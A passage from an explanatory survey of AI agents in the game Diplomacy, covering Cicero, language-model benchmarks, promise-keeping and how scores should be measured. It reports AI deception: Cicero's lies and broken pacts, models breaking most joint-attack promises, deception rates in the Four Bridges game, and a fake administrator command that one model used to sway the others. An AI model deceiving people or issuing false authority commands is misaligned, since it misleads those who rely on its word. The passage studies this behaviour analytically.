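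For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues organised 24 games between people and Cicero, in which people played for more than 200 hours in total. They translated messages into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for who does what to whom. This let them separate proposals about particular moves from general conversation, and compare what players discussed with what they later ordered.

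Cicero consistently outplayed the human players but was weaker than they were at deception and persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that it won mainly through strategy. Their study tested Cicero's negotiation more carefully than the league did, since a high score in the league could come from either strategy or negotiation.

Although Cicero's messages persuaded only weakly, they may still have been useful. Cicero may gain a lot by telling an ally which province it will support, because this coordinates their plans even if the ally already wanted to attack there. A player who never answers may also look hostile or absent, so even ordinary politeness could protect Cicero from attack. Testing this would require a version of Cicero with the same planner but no messages, playing full-press games against the same kind of opponents.

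According to *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra saw a different kind of innovation in Cicero than in Diplodocus, because Cicero had learned to exploit features of the communication phase. His account shows that Cicero could sometimes surprise an expert in conversation but, unlike the 24 games, not how often this worked.

### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, and said it would never intentionally backstab them. Their technical reason was that Cicero generated its messages from intents, and its own part of each intent came from the orders it currently planned to give. If its plan later changed, Cicero might break a promise, but the promise would have matched its plan when it was made.

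Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception*, the survey discussed earlier, which appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They used Cicero's own conversations:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack.
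- In another exchange as France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a technical failure had stopped Cicero for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It replied, "I am on the phone with my gf."

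The cases don't all count equally against Meta's claim. In the second and third, Cicero could have meant its promise and then found a better plan. Breaking the promise would then be a betrayal, but not a lie. It would still be dishonest by the survey's standard, which requires speakers to keep their commitments as well as mean them. So the disagreement is partly about what "honest" means.

A change of plan can't explain the first case so easily, because Cicero made its promise to England after agreeing with Germany to attack. The statement about a girlfriend was false, and an intent couldn't keep it accurate because it had nothing to do with orders. People often explain an absence this way, and a network trained on their messages learned to do the same.

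Cicero's design makes these failures less surprising. An intent steered each message but didn't determine every word. A past promise affected Cicero's next plan only through the network's predictions about what people do after making such promises, so nothing obliged Cicero to keep it. The filter that withheld harmful messages could also leave an ally unaware of an attack without Cicero saying anything false. The design probably made Cicero more truthful about its immediate orders than many human players, but Meta's broader claim was too strong.

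### Language models without Diplomacy training

Cicero needed millions of human messages and several specialised networks. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and colleagues instead used general language models with no training for Diplomacy. They built a program, called a harness, to connect a model to the game.

The harness describes the board in text. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, it lists the neighbouring provinces, nearby enemy units, the closest supply centres and the routes to them. The harness also gives each model recent orders, a private diary and a list of its relationships, from enemy to ally. The models exchange messages and then choose from a list of legal moves. If an order is invalid, the harness prompts the model again, and if the model still doesn't give a valid order, the unit holds.

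The example text that Duffy and colleagues print lists Tyrolia among the nearest supply centres, although it isn't one. If the models received the same information during games, the harness may have caused some of their mistakes.

To compare models, the researchers always had the tested model play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Each model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, up to 1925. Its score was:

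years survived + supply centres + a bonus for each year left after a win

The published scores fit this formula if years are counted from 1900. A France that survives until 1925 with ten centres then gets 25 + 10 = 35 points. If it wins in 1915 with 18 centres, it gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. These are the published averages:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
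| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six are too close to rank with 20 games each, but they are clearly ahead of the bottom five. Survival alone earns 25 points, so the differences in play are larger than they look. If Gemma survived every game, it finished with only about four centres, one more than France has at the start.

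Duffy and colleagues report that larger models generally did better, but Llama 3.3 70B, which they class as small, outscored Qwen3-235B, which they class as large. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The harness therefore measures something related to general ability, but a model whose answers people prefer isn't necessarily good at Diplomacy.

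### Illegal orders and cautious play

The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. The models rarely ordered supports, and those they did order were often invalid. A support order is harder to write than a move because it has to name another unit and match what that unit will do.

To find better prompts without running whole games, the researchers replayed a single turn 30 to 120 times. A short second list of possible moves reduced errors. So did an explanation of support with 12 examples, though the explanation mostly improved moves and had little effect on supports. Leaving out past orders also helped, because the prompted models tended to be influenced by what units had done before. By contrast, DipNet, which was trained to interpret this information, predicted human orders slightly better when it could see the previous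 turn's orders.

The models also played too cautiously. With the original prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 percent of the time. The researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, and in the last they told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The hold rate fell to 45.8, then 40.8, then 24.1 percent. With the last prompt, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three, and captured almost twice as many centres.

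This improvement came mainly from attacking more, and the first aggressive prompt told models to support their own attacks before their allies'. A full-press score can therefore rise a great deal without any improvement in negotiation, and a low score may reflect a poor prompt. The main ranking used simple prompts to measure the models' ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't show how well each could play with good instructions.

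### Does talking hold a strong model back?

Although o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score in full-press games, which allow messages, the other players regarded them very differently. o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations were slowing it down, because it tended not to take centres from allies. They had both models play again without messages, and o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1.

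The no-press difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021) and the full-press one was not (p = 0.79), but this doesn't establish that messages changed o3's advantage. The two gaps differ by about 2.5 points, and the published p-values imply a standard error of nearly 3 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. Even if the effect is real, it may have arisen because talking helped Kimi-K2 more than o3, not because it hurt o3.

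Friendships could also be worthwhile against stronger opponents. Six copies of a small model may not punish a player for making enemies, but experienced people would. Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weak opponents but became much more restrained against stronger ones.

### Promises and persuasion among models

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in the models' messages and to judge whether the next orders kept them. They did this for four models, in eight games each. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises per game and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent. The rates varied greatly with the type of promise:

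| Model | Defence broken | Neutrality broken | Joint attack broken | Support broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Promises of defence include non-aggression pacts. The researchers suggest that the models understood how much each promise would restrict their strategy and broke the most restrictive ones. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are difficult to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a valid order that matches the ally's. These models often failed to do so, and a failure to act counted as a broken promise.

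Kimi-K2's 49 percent for defence is better evidence of betrayal, since keeping a non-aggression pact takes little skill. But another language model made that judgement. When the researchers checked 50 messages with differently configured versions of GPT-4o, the versions agreed 84 percent of the time. That is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance, and versions of one model may share the same errors.

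The harness results give little support to the idea that the best players lie most. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises of the four models but scored only about one point less than Kimi-K2, which broke the most. Mistral Small broke many promises and scored poorly. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an earlier account of matches between language models, had said in its subtitle that the most successful ones learned to lie and betray.

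In another experiment, the researchers set up a position from 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. One model played Turkey and had a single negotiation phase to improve these relationships, while copies of Mistral Small played the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but even lies succeeded only 11 percent of the time.

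A fake administrator's command was more effective. Turkey told the other models that they had to obey it, and 31 percent of these attempts succeeded. On average, the command shifted allegiance more than twice as much as the best ordinary method. This trick exploits a weakness in how language models follow instructions, so it has little to do with diplomacy between people. A model may also change its stated relationship with Turkey without changing its orders, and the experiment tested only one model as the target.

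Li and colleagues compared models with people more directly, using the eight tactics they had labelled in human games. The models negotiated in a different style from people, and further training could make their style more human. That may help a model fit in with human partners, but it can learn the style of good negotiators without learning when to make a particular offer.

### Training and coaching a language model

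Language models can also learn from their own games. In Guan and colleagues' *Richelieu* (2024), a model plays against copies of itself and stores its experience in a memory for later use. The model plans, negotiates and reflects on earlier decisions without learning from human games.

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) pairs an agent that makes decisions in the game with another that builds a "skill bank", a collection of reusable strategies. The two improve together over repeated games. Untrained models often began to play defensively and stopped cooperating against strong opponents, and they struggled to track other players' intentions from one round to the next. The skill bank improved performance in Diplomacy by at least 8.8 percent.

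A strategy such as "offer peace to the neighbour you aren't attacking" is easier to reuse than a particular set of orders, since it applies to many positions. It may still fail against players with different habits. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from better negotiation and how much from better use of units, as with the improvement from aggressive prompts.

In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a league that was running in October 2026, people coach Claude by submitting prompts, and Claude plays all seven powers. Before each movement turn, a power can send one public message and up to six private letters. For each power, Claude receives the prompt, the board, two years of history, the letters sent to that power and the power's private notes.

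Players can attach promises that software can check, such as staying out of a province or supporting a unit. The server records every breach as a "stab" and marks it on the map. These promises resemble the contracts of Kramár and colleagues, except that players can break them. Recording breaches this way would make broken promises easier to study than having another model interpret ordinary messages, although vague promises would still go uncounted.

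Because one model family plays every seat, the league ranks prompts rather than models. The league keeps the seats anonymous, so players can't recognise an ally from an earlier game. When a game reaches the turn limit, each power scores its share of the supply centres.

### What current models do in other games

The published harness scores are for 2025 models, and newer models have replaced most of those. Some of the clearest evidence of how well recent models negotiate comes from other games.

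In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they find and execute its leader. The models invented convincing stories, coordinated secret plans, and worked together to expose such plans. Patel found that they were still limited in long-term strategy.

These are impressive social skills, but the evil players start the game knowing who their teammates are, and they win or lose together. Diplomacy players have no guaranteed allies. A model that can conspire with a known teammate may still choose the wrong ally or fail to notice when an alliance is no longer worthwhile.

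*Four Bridges* (2026) measured how readily models deceive. In its game, an agent that knows about a deadly room can warn the others, stay silent or lure them into it. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6 percent of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. A model's developer was a poor predictor of its behaviour, with deception rates ranging from 6 to 90 percent among GPT models and from 59 to 100 percent among Claude models.

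Among the deceptive models, the two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent, whereas Grok 4.6 most often said nothing or went along with a plan that put someone there. The results were still similar, so a model's willingness to deceive was a poor indicator of how much its deception achieved. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94 percent of all runs, including most of those with an honest informed agent, and only full disclosure made a clear difference.

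How often a model breaks its commitments also depends on the game. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 kept every commitment in one game and broke 61.9 percent in another. Every model they tested broke almost no commitments in some games and almost all of them in others, so a Diplomacy player cannot judge how far to trust a particular model from its rate in another game.

Their restaurant game shows that agents can break commitments at similar rates but play differently. The GPT model they tested broke 97 percent of its commitments, almost as many as Llama 4 Maverick. But the Llama agents usually ordered the cheap meal, while the GPT agents settled on the expensive one every time. The Llama agents averaged 2.99 points each and the GPT agents 2.00, which is what players get when nobody cooperates.

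## What a Diplomacy score measures

Two agents with the same Diplomacy score can play very differently. A score is a fair basis for comparison only if it is reliable and valid. It is reliable if the same agent would rank about as high after playing other powers, meeting other opponents or playing another batch of games. It is valid if it rises with the ability that researchers say it measures. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, an agent that wins through tactics may win just as often in a second thousand games, but those wins don't show that it can negotiate.

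### Some powers are easier than others

The powers don't have equal chances, as the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected show:

| Power | Won alone | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| Russia | 6.6% | 39.8% |
| France | 6.1% | 25.7% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 40.4% |
| England | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Austria | 4.3% | 48.1% |
| Italy | 3.6% | 40.2% |

Turkey wins about twice as often as Italy. If every game had a winner and the proportions stayed the same, Turkey would win about 19 percent of games and Italy about 10 percent. An average agent that always played Turkey would therefore look better than average. No single handicap corrects for this, because the ranking of the powers depends on what the score counts. For example, Russia wins more often than England but also loses all its centres more often.

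Researchers can balance the test by having each agent play every power equally often, for example by rotating seven agents through the seven seats. Random assignment, which Anthony and colleagues used, is fair on average but can be uneven in a short series.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* instead gave the tested model France in every game to reduce the variation in results. This is fair because every model faces the same task, but results from human games suggest that it removes little noise. In those games, win rates differ between powers with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, while the result of a single game, counted as a win or not, has a standard deviation of about 23 points. The gaps between powers could be wider for language models, but they would have to be far wider to matter much.

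Having the model always play France also narrows what the test covers. Players eliminate France less often than any other power, and its fate depends mostly on two neighbours. When France wins, Germany survives in 22 percent of games and England in 26 percent, compared with 77 percent for distant Turkey. Austria, which other players eliminate in almost half of all games, would be a harder test of whether a model can talk its neighbours out of an early attack. The researchers list the restriction to France as a limitation and recommend testing all seven powers. Gray and colleagues reported SearchBot's results by power, so readers can check whether one or two powers produced most of its score.

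### Why one rating is not enough

A 1v6 match and its reverse answer different questions. One A among six Bs shows how well A does in a world of Bs. One B among six As shows how well B does in a world of As, where the As also have to deal with one another. Both results can be above the 14.3 percent that equal players would average, or both can be below it. Three pairs of programs from earlier experiments show the possibilities:

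| Program A | Program B | One A among six Bs | One B among six As |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPPI-1 | DipNet | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| Imitation network with search | The same network without search | 15.8% | 28.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |

FPPI-1 is clearly stronger than DipNet in both settings. In the second pair, whichever program plays alone does better than average, perhaps because the six copies of the other make similar mistakes. In the third, whichever program plays alone does badly, which fits the idea that each program has its own way of cooperating. Anthony and colleagues compare such matches to evolution, where a few individuals with a new behaviour may or may not invade an established population.

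Rating systems usually assume that each agent has one strength, whoever it plays. In the Plackett–Luce model, an agent's chance of finishing first is its own strength divided by the total strength of all the players. If A has strength r and each of six Bs has strength 1, then:

- A's chance against six Bs = r/(r + 6)
- B's chance against six As = 1/(1 + 6r)

One result therefore predicts the other. FPPI-2, the program that did best against other newly trained programs, scored 19.4 percent against six DipNets. That gives r = 1.44, so one DipNet among six FPPI-2s should score about 10 percent, but it scored 0.8 percent. The prediction is even worse for DORA and SearchBot. DORA scored 11.0 percent against six SearchBots, which implies that SearchBot is the stronger program and should score about 18 percent among six DORAs, but it scored 1.1 percent. The calculation is approximate because these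 scores include shared draws, but draws can't plausibly explain such large gaps.

A rating also depends on how the researchers rank the players in each game. The self-play version of DipNet had a slightly lower TrueSkill rating than the original, although it did better in the 1v6 matches between them. Paquette and colleagues calculated the ratings from 1,378 games, with a randomly chosen program playing each power. They ranked survivors by how many centres they held and eliminated players by how long they lasted. A program could therefore raise its rating by outlasting a mixed group of programs, whereas the match results counted solo wins against one program.

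Even careful researchers can overlook such reversals. Anthony and colleagues write that FPPI-2 had the best result against every opponent, but in their figures FPPI-1 did better against the programs that imitate people. They also found that one version of FPPI-2, from partway through training, beat every earlier version but lost to every later version by more than the earlier ones did. It had apparently learned to beat earlier versions in a way that later ones could exploit.

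*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each game as a ballot that ranks its seven players, then combines the ballots with voting rules. It tested these rules on 31,049 human games with 52,958 players, or about four games per player, using rankings from some games to predict the finishing order in others. Three rules had significantly lower error than Elo. Two were forms of approval voting, which in effect credit a player for finishing in the top two or the top three. The third was Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a player beats in head-to-head comparisons. The Borda count, which gives points for every finishing position, did significantly worse than Elo. Even a better voting rule produces a single ranking, so it can't show that one agent does best among humanlike players and another among programs.

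Another option is to keep changing the opponents. In *Agent Island* (2026), each game has seven randomly chosen language models with anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they confer privately, make their pitches and vote one player out. The last two then make a final pitch, and the eliminated players choose the winner. The results are used to calculate Plackett–Luce ratings, which depend less on any one opponent than a score from playing six copies of the same model would. The ratings still depend on the pool, so a deceptive model could rise in the ranking without getting any better if many trusting models joined.

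### How many games are enough

Suppose that every game has one winner and an agent wins one seventh of the time. Score a win as 1 and anything else as 0. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), so its standard deviation is:

√(1/7 × 6/7) = 0.35, or 35 percentage points.

The standard error, the typical error in an average over n games, is 35/√n points. With 20 games it is about 7.8 points, more than half the rate being measured. An average agent would win none of the 20 games about 5 percent of the time, and six or more about as often.

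A 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors. For a margin of 2 points:

1.96 × 0.35/√n = 0.02, which gives n ≈ 1,200.

To measure the difference between two agents to within 2 points, researchers would need about 2,400 games for each. That is more than they would need to measure one agent's average equally precisely, because both averages contain error.

Small, fast programs can play that many games. Anthony and colleagues reported their match results to within half a point, which could take up to 19,000 games per pairing if every game were all or nothing. Language models cost more to run. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, testing one model over 20 games cost from $15 (Mistral Small) to $250 (o3). At those prices, 1,200 games would cost about $900 to $15,000 per model.

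Small samples can still reveal large effects. The most aggressive prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins from three of ten games to nine of ten, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. But ten games would be too few to distinguish two models whose true win rates were 15 and 20 percent.

Researchers usually need fewer games for the same precision when the score gives partial credit. If every game ended in an equal three-way draw, an average agent would get a third of a point in three games out of seven and nothing in the other four. Its average would still be one seventh, but the standard deviation would be about 16 points instead of the 35 under all-or-nothing scoring, so the same precision would take only two ninths as many games. Real scores fall between these extremes. Diplodocus-High averaged 27 percent over 50 games under sum-of-squares scoring,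 with a standard error of 4 points. An all-or-nothing score with the same average would have had a standard error of 6.3 points, so sum-of-squares scoring gave the same precision with about 40 percent as many games.

Sum-of-squares scoring reduces noise, but it also rewards centres that don't help an agent win. Scores also depend on the rule for ending a game. In online games, SearchBot proposed a draw if it hadn't gained a centre for two years, or if it expected a lower score from playing on. Xu and colleagues also report how often an agent wins, finishes with the most centres, merely survives or loses everything, which makes it easier to see how it earned its points.

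Averages over very few games can be badly misleading. In the tournament with Diplodocus, the two highest averages were 35 percent, from a person who had played two games, and 29 percent, from a person who had played one. Bakhtin and colleagues left such players out of their ranking. They also started their Elo calculation by assuming that everyone was about average, so a player needed sustained good results to rise far above the middle.

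Replaying one turn many times is cheaper than playing full games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* uses this method to compare prompts and estimates that it takes about one eightieth as much text, with 120 repetitions costing less than $10. However, replaying one turn can't show whether a promise made in 1903 is still useful in 1908, and a result from one position may not hold in others.

### Does tactical skill hide social skill?

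Even an exact score may measure the wrong ability. Suppose two agents are equal except that one gains 12 points from better tactics and the other gains 4 from better negotiation. The first will rank higher, although the second is the better negotiator. This is a practical concern because a study of Cicero's games against people concluded that it won mainly through strategy.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cooperate to Compete* that Diplomacy is so complex that planning ability matters more than how agents deal with one another, so they designed a simplified relative of Risk. It has four players and 12 territories. Ten of the territories are grouped into four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control movement across the map. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions in opposite corners, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the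 territories they own or border.

On each turn, a player places new troops and may then attack, move troops or place up to two troops on an opponent's territory as support. The player can also open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Agreements are not binding. Unlike Diplomacy, the game uses dice to decide battles, and this chance adds some noise.

Forty people played 82 games in total, each game against three language models drawn from a pool of six. Models then replayed the same starting positions from the human seat, which makes the comparison more precise. People won 41.5 percent of their games, and the pool of models averaged 22.0 percent in the same seats. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent, which is not significantly different from the human result.

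People bargained harder than the models, closing deals in 83.5 percent of negotiations, compared with 94.0 percent for the pool. (The paper's introduction gives the human figure as 73.5 percent.) They promised support 0.06 times per deal, against 0.38 for the models. People kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and the pool kept 70.2 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners, but that holds only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

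To test whether negotiation affects who wins, the researchers changed one agent at a time over 162 starting positions:

| Change to the agent | Win rate | Difference from 22.2% significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | Yes |
| Told to deal with one partner only | 16.7% | No |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% | Yes |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | Yes |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Yes |

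The other three players could still talk, so they could make deals against the silent agent. Its result therefore shows that being left out of negotiations hurts a player, but not that better negotiators win more. The three successful prompts are better evidence of that because they changed how the agents bargained without changing the rules. However, these agents played against models that accepted most offers outright, and a hard bargainer might do worse against people who walk away.

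A Diplomacy player has to see which support order would be decisive before offering it to an ally, so cooperating well takes some tactical skill. A game with much simpler tactics tests bargaining more directly, but it doesn't test whether players can work out what is worth bargaining over.

### Removing the messages

Defenders of Diplomacy as a test can reply that researchers can isolate the social part without a new game. Researchers can remove the messages while keeping the agent, the map and the opponents the same. If the score falls, the messages were helping. They can also replace the messages with meaningless ones to check whether the content matters, or give the same planner two different negotiators. Changing the partners tests whether an agent can cooperate with players whose habits it hasn't learned. Welfare Diplomacy changes the goal so that the score rewards joint gains.

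This is a good reply in principle, but it requires many games. Testing whether messages help one model more than another takes four sets of games, with and without messages for each model, and the errors in all four add up. With all-or-nothing scoring and average scores near one seventh, a margin of error of 2 percentage points would take about 4,700 games in each set. Even a margin of 10 points would take about 190. The comparison of o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without messages used 20 games per model in the full-press test, which helps explain why it was inconclusive.

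Diplomacy without messages still requires some social skill, since players can signal with their orders. The difference between an agent's scores with and without messages measures what it gains from talking, which is only part of its ability to cooperate.

### Prompts, illegal orders and prior knowledge

As the aggressive prompts showed, a language model's score also depends on its instructions. Researchers can give every model the same plain prompt, which may suit some models better than others, or tune a prompt for each. These two approaches may produce different rankings.

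Illegal orders also make scores harder to interpret. If 10 percent of a model's orders are illegal, and the errors are independent, a player with eight units will have at least one failed order in 57 percent of turns. The effect on the score depends on the software. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a unit given an illegal order holds, but other software allows ten attempts and then counts the game as lost. The same model, with equally good plans, could therefore look cautious in one test and incompetent in the other.

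Models may also have read about Diplomacy during training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes the game as resistant to memorisation because it is so open-ended, but it also suggests that the models held their units too often because they had seen little writing on Diplomacy strategy. Both claims can be partly true, since a model can't memorise the answer to a position that depends on six other players, but it can know standard openings, common alliances and which provinces border one another. A model that has read more strategy articles would score higher without being better at planning or negotiation in general.

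O'Neill and colleagues left real place names out of their game partly for this reason. Diplomacy researchers could use one of the more than 100 other maps that players have designed, or rename the provinces on the standard map. If a model's score fell sharply when only the names changed, the model was probably relying on what it had read.

### Finding out where a model fails

A low score doesn't show whether a model misread the board, planned badly or trusted the wrong player. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes by combining Diplomacy with simpler tasks. These include 1,280 single-agent planning problems, three board games (noughts and crosses, Connect Four and chess) and the cooperative card game Hanabi.

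The researchers also asked the models factual questions about Diplomacy positions. Some were easy, such as which places Russia controls. Others required combining several facts, such as which territories France can attack and how much support each attack needs. Nearly all the models did well on simple questions about locations and borders but much worse on questions about possible attacks. A model that can't answer the harder questions will struggle to plan, however well it negotiates.

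Comparing games with and without negotiation gave a less clear diagnosis. These are results for two models in a setting with four agents, and the models are from 2024, so they illustrate the method more than current abilities:

| | o1, no negotiation | o1, negotiation | GPT-4o, no negotiation | GPT-4o, negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 70% | 85% | 55% | 62% |
| Successful attacks | 44% | 83% | 33% | 37% |
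| Final supply centres | 17 | 10 | 15 | 17 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction disrupted o1's planning, but a simpler explanation is that o1 became more peaceful. A larger share of its orders succeeded when it could negotiate, which is hard to explain if its planning was disrupted. They also report that it gave fewer orders of every kind. In games with six agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled about nine of o1's messages peaceful for every one it labelled hostile, compared with about three for GPT-4o.

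The other players also accepted 67 percent of o1's proposals and only 37 percent of GPT-4o's. By that measure o1 was the more persuasive negotiator, yet it finished with fewer centres when it could talk. It may have been good at getting others to agree to deals that didn't help it win, a possibility we would miss if we looked at only the acceptance rate or only the number of centres.

Yao and colleagues left Diplomacy out of their overall average because few of the models played it well. That is reasonable, since a test that nearly every model fails can't rank them. Leaving Diplomacy out also means a model could lead their overall table without being good at the game.

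### From the board to real diplomacy

Even a score that isolated negotiation would measure it only in a board game. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers and other records and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven of those used stand-ins such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

They argue that these games leave out much of what makes foreign policy hard. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a single goal, whereas governments can negotiate the rules themselves and pursue security, trade and re-election at the same time. Governments also often disagree about what would count as success. A Diplomacy score gives no direct credit for how players reached an agreement, which can matter as much to diplomats as its terms.

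Pozniak and Sania therefore oppose ranking models by their overall skill at diplomacy. They propose testing specific tasks instead, such as checking whether parties are complying with an agreement, and comparing how well people, models and the two together do them. A person would remain responsible for the decision. Diplomacy can still help researchers study how agents make and break alliances, but winning the game doesn't show that a model can help negotiate a ceasefire.

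## Diplomacy beside Atari, Go, poker and StarCraft

Programs now match or beat top human players at Go, poker and StarCraft II, and beat a standard human score on the usual set of Atari games. Each of these games shares something with Diplomacy. Go also has no chance, poker can have six players, and StarCraft players have an enormous choice of actions. The cooperative card game Hanabi depends on partners understanding one another's signals. If a method from one of these games also works in Diplomacy, the difficulty it addresses is not unique to Diplomacy.

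The table describes the versions that researchers have mostly used. Its action counts cover one player at one decision, not all players together.

| Game | Players | Zero-sum | Chance | Hidden information | Simultaneous moves | Legal actions for one player | Communication | Need for allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 1 | Not applicable | None originally | A little | No | 18 | None | No |
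| Go | 2 | Yes | None | None | No | Up to 362 | None | No |
| Two-player poker | 2 | Yes | Shuffled cards | Opponent's cards | No | Fold, call or thousands of raise sizes | Bets only | No |
| Six-player poker | 6 | Yes | Shuffled cards | Opponents' cards | No | As above | Bets only | No, and collusion is forbidden |
| StarCraft II | 2 | Yes | Very little | Most of the map | Yes, in real time | About 10^26 | None needed | No |
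| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | No, shared score | Shuffled cards | A player's own cards | No | Up to 20 with two players | Limited hints | Everyone is a partner |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Yes, under usual scoring | Only the draw for powers | Private messages, in full-press | Yes | 990 for France at the start, about 10^7 with five units | Orders alone, or free messages | Yes |

The Atari figure comes from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, and a player may also pass. A Hanabi player with five cards can play or discard any of them, or name one of five colours or five numbers in a partner's hand, which makes 20 actions. The StarCraft figure is an estimate by the DeepMind team that built AlphaStar, a program that plays the game. The Diplomacy figures are the count of France's opening orders and the estimate based on Paquette and colleagues'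 average of 26 orders per unit.

Published comparisons between games sometimes use figures that measure different things. Anthony and colleagues compare Diplomacy's 10^21 to 10^64 actions per turn with fewer than 100 in chess, but the Diplomacy range covers all seven players and the chess figure only one. A single Diplomacy player still has far more actions than a chess player, but even with 17 units has fewer than AlphaStar's designers estimated for StarCraft.

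StarCraft players act many times a minute, so one poor action rarely matters much. A typical no-press Diplomacy game has only about 20 movement turns, and a support order that doesn't match the supported unit's order can waste one of them.

### Atari: learning from pixels

The Arcade Learning Environment gives programs a common way to play dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent should do well in as many games as possible without information about any particular one. The agent usually receives only the screen image, so it has to learn what the moving shapes are and which of them matter.

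The Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, was the first program to reach human level in a large share of these games. It looks at several recent frames together, because one frame can't show which way a ball is moving. For each possible action, the network estimates Q, the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After every action, training moves the estimate towards:

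reward received + γ × the highest Q in the next position

Suppose hitting a ball earns 1 point, the best action in the next position has an estimated value of 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network had estimated 4, training raises its estimate.

DQN compares the values of all 18 actions in Atari, which would be impractical with the millions available to a Diplomacy player. DipNet avoids this problem by choosing orders one unit at a time. A harder problem is that the value of an action in Diplomacy depends on the other players' policies, whereas an Atari game responds to the joystick by the same rules throughout training. Supporting Italy may be worth a lot while Italy returns favours but very little once Italy has learned to exploit them, so a network that learned the first value would then have to revise it.

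The Atari games also weaken the case that Diplomacy is special because it involves no chance. Machado and colleagues point out that the console had no randomness, so the same sequence of actions always produced the same game. A program could score highly by memorising a good sequence without learning to react to the screen. They therefore introduced "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* sets the probability of a repeat at 25 percent.

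Researchers made Atari harder by adding chance. Diplomacy has no dice, but a memorised sequence of moves would still be of little use because the other six players would not repeat their own moves. Paquette and colleagues write that the lack of chance sets Diplomacy apart from previous benchmarks, but their examples are Hanabi, poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft. They mention Atari and Go only later in the paper.

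Machado and colleagues also warn that a higher score does not always mean progress. In some games, an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what people would consider the point of the game. A Diplomacy program has a similar fault if it takes an ally's centre just before a draw because its scoring system rewards centres.

By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten a standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual set. Researchers still use Atari to study how quickly programs learn, but few would now choose it to test whether a program can reach human level.

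### Go: tree search and self-play

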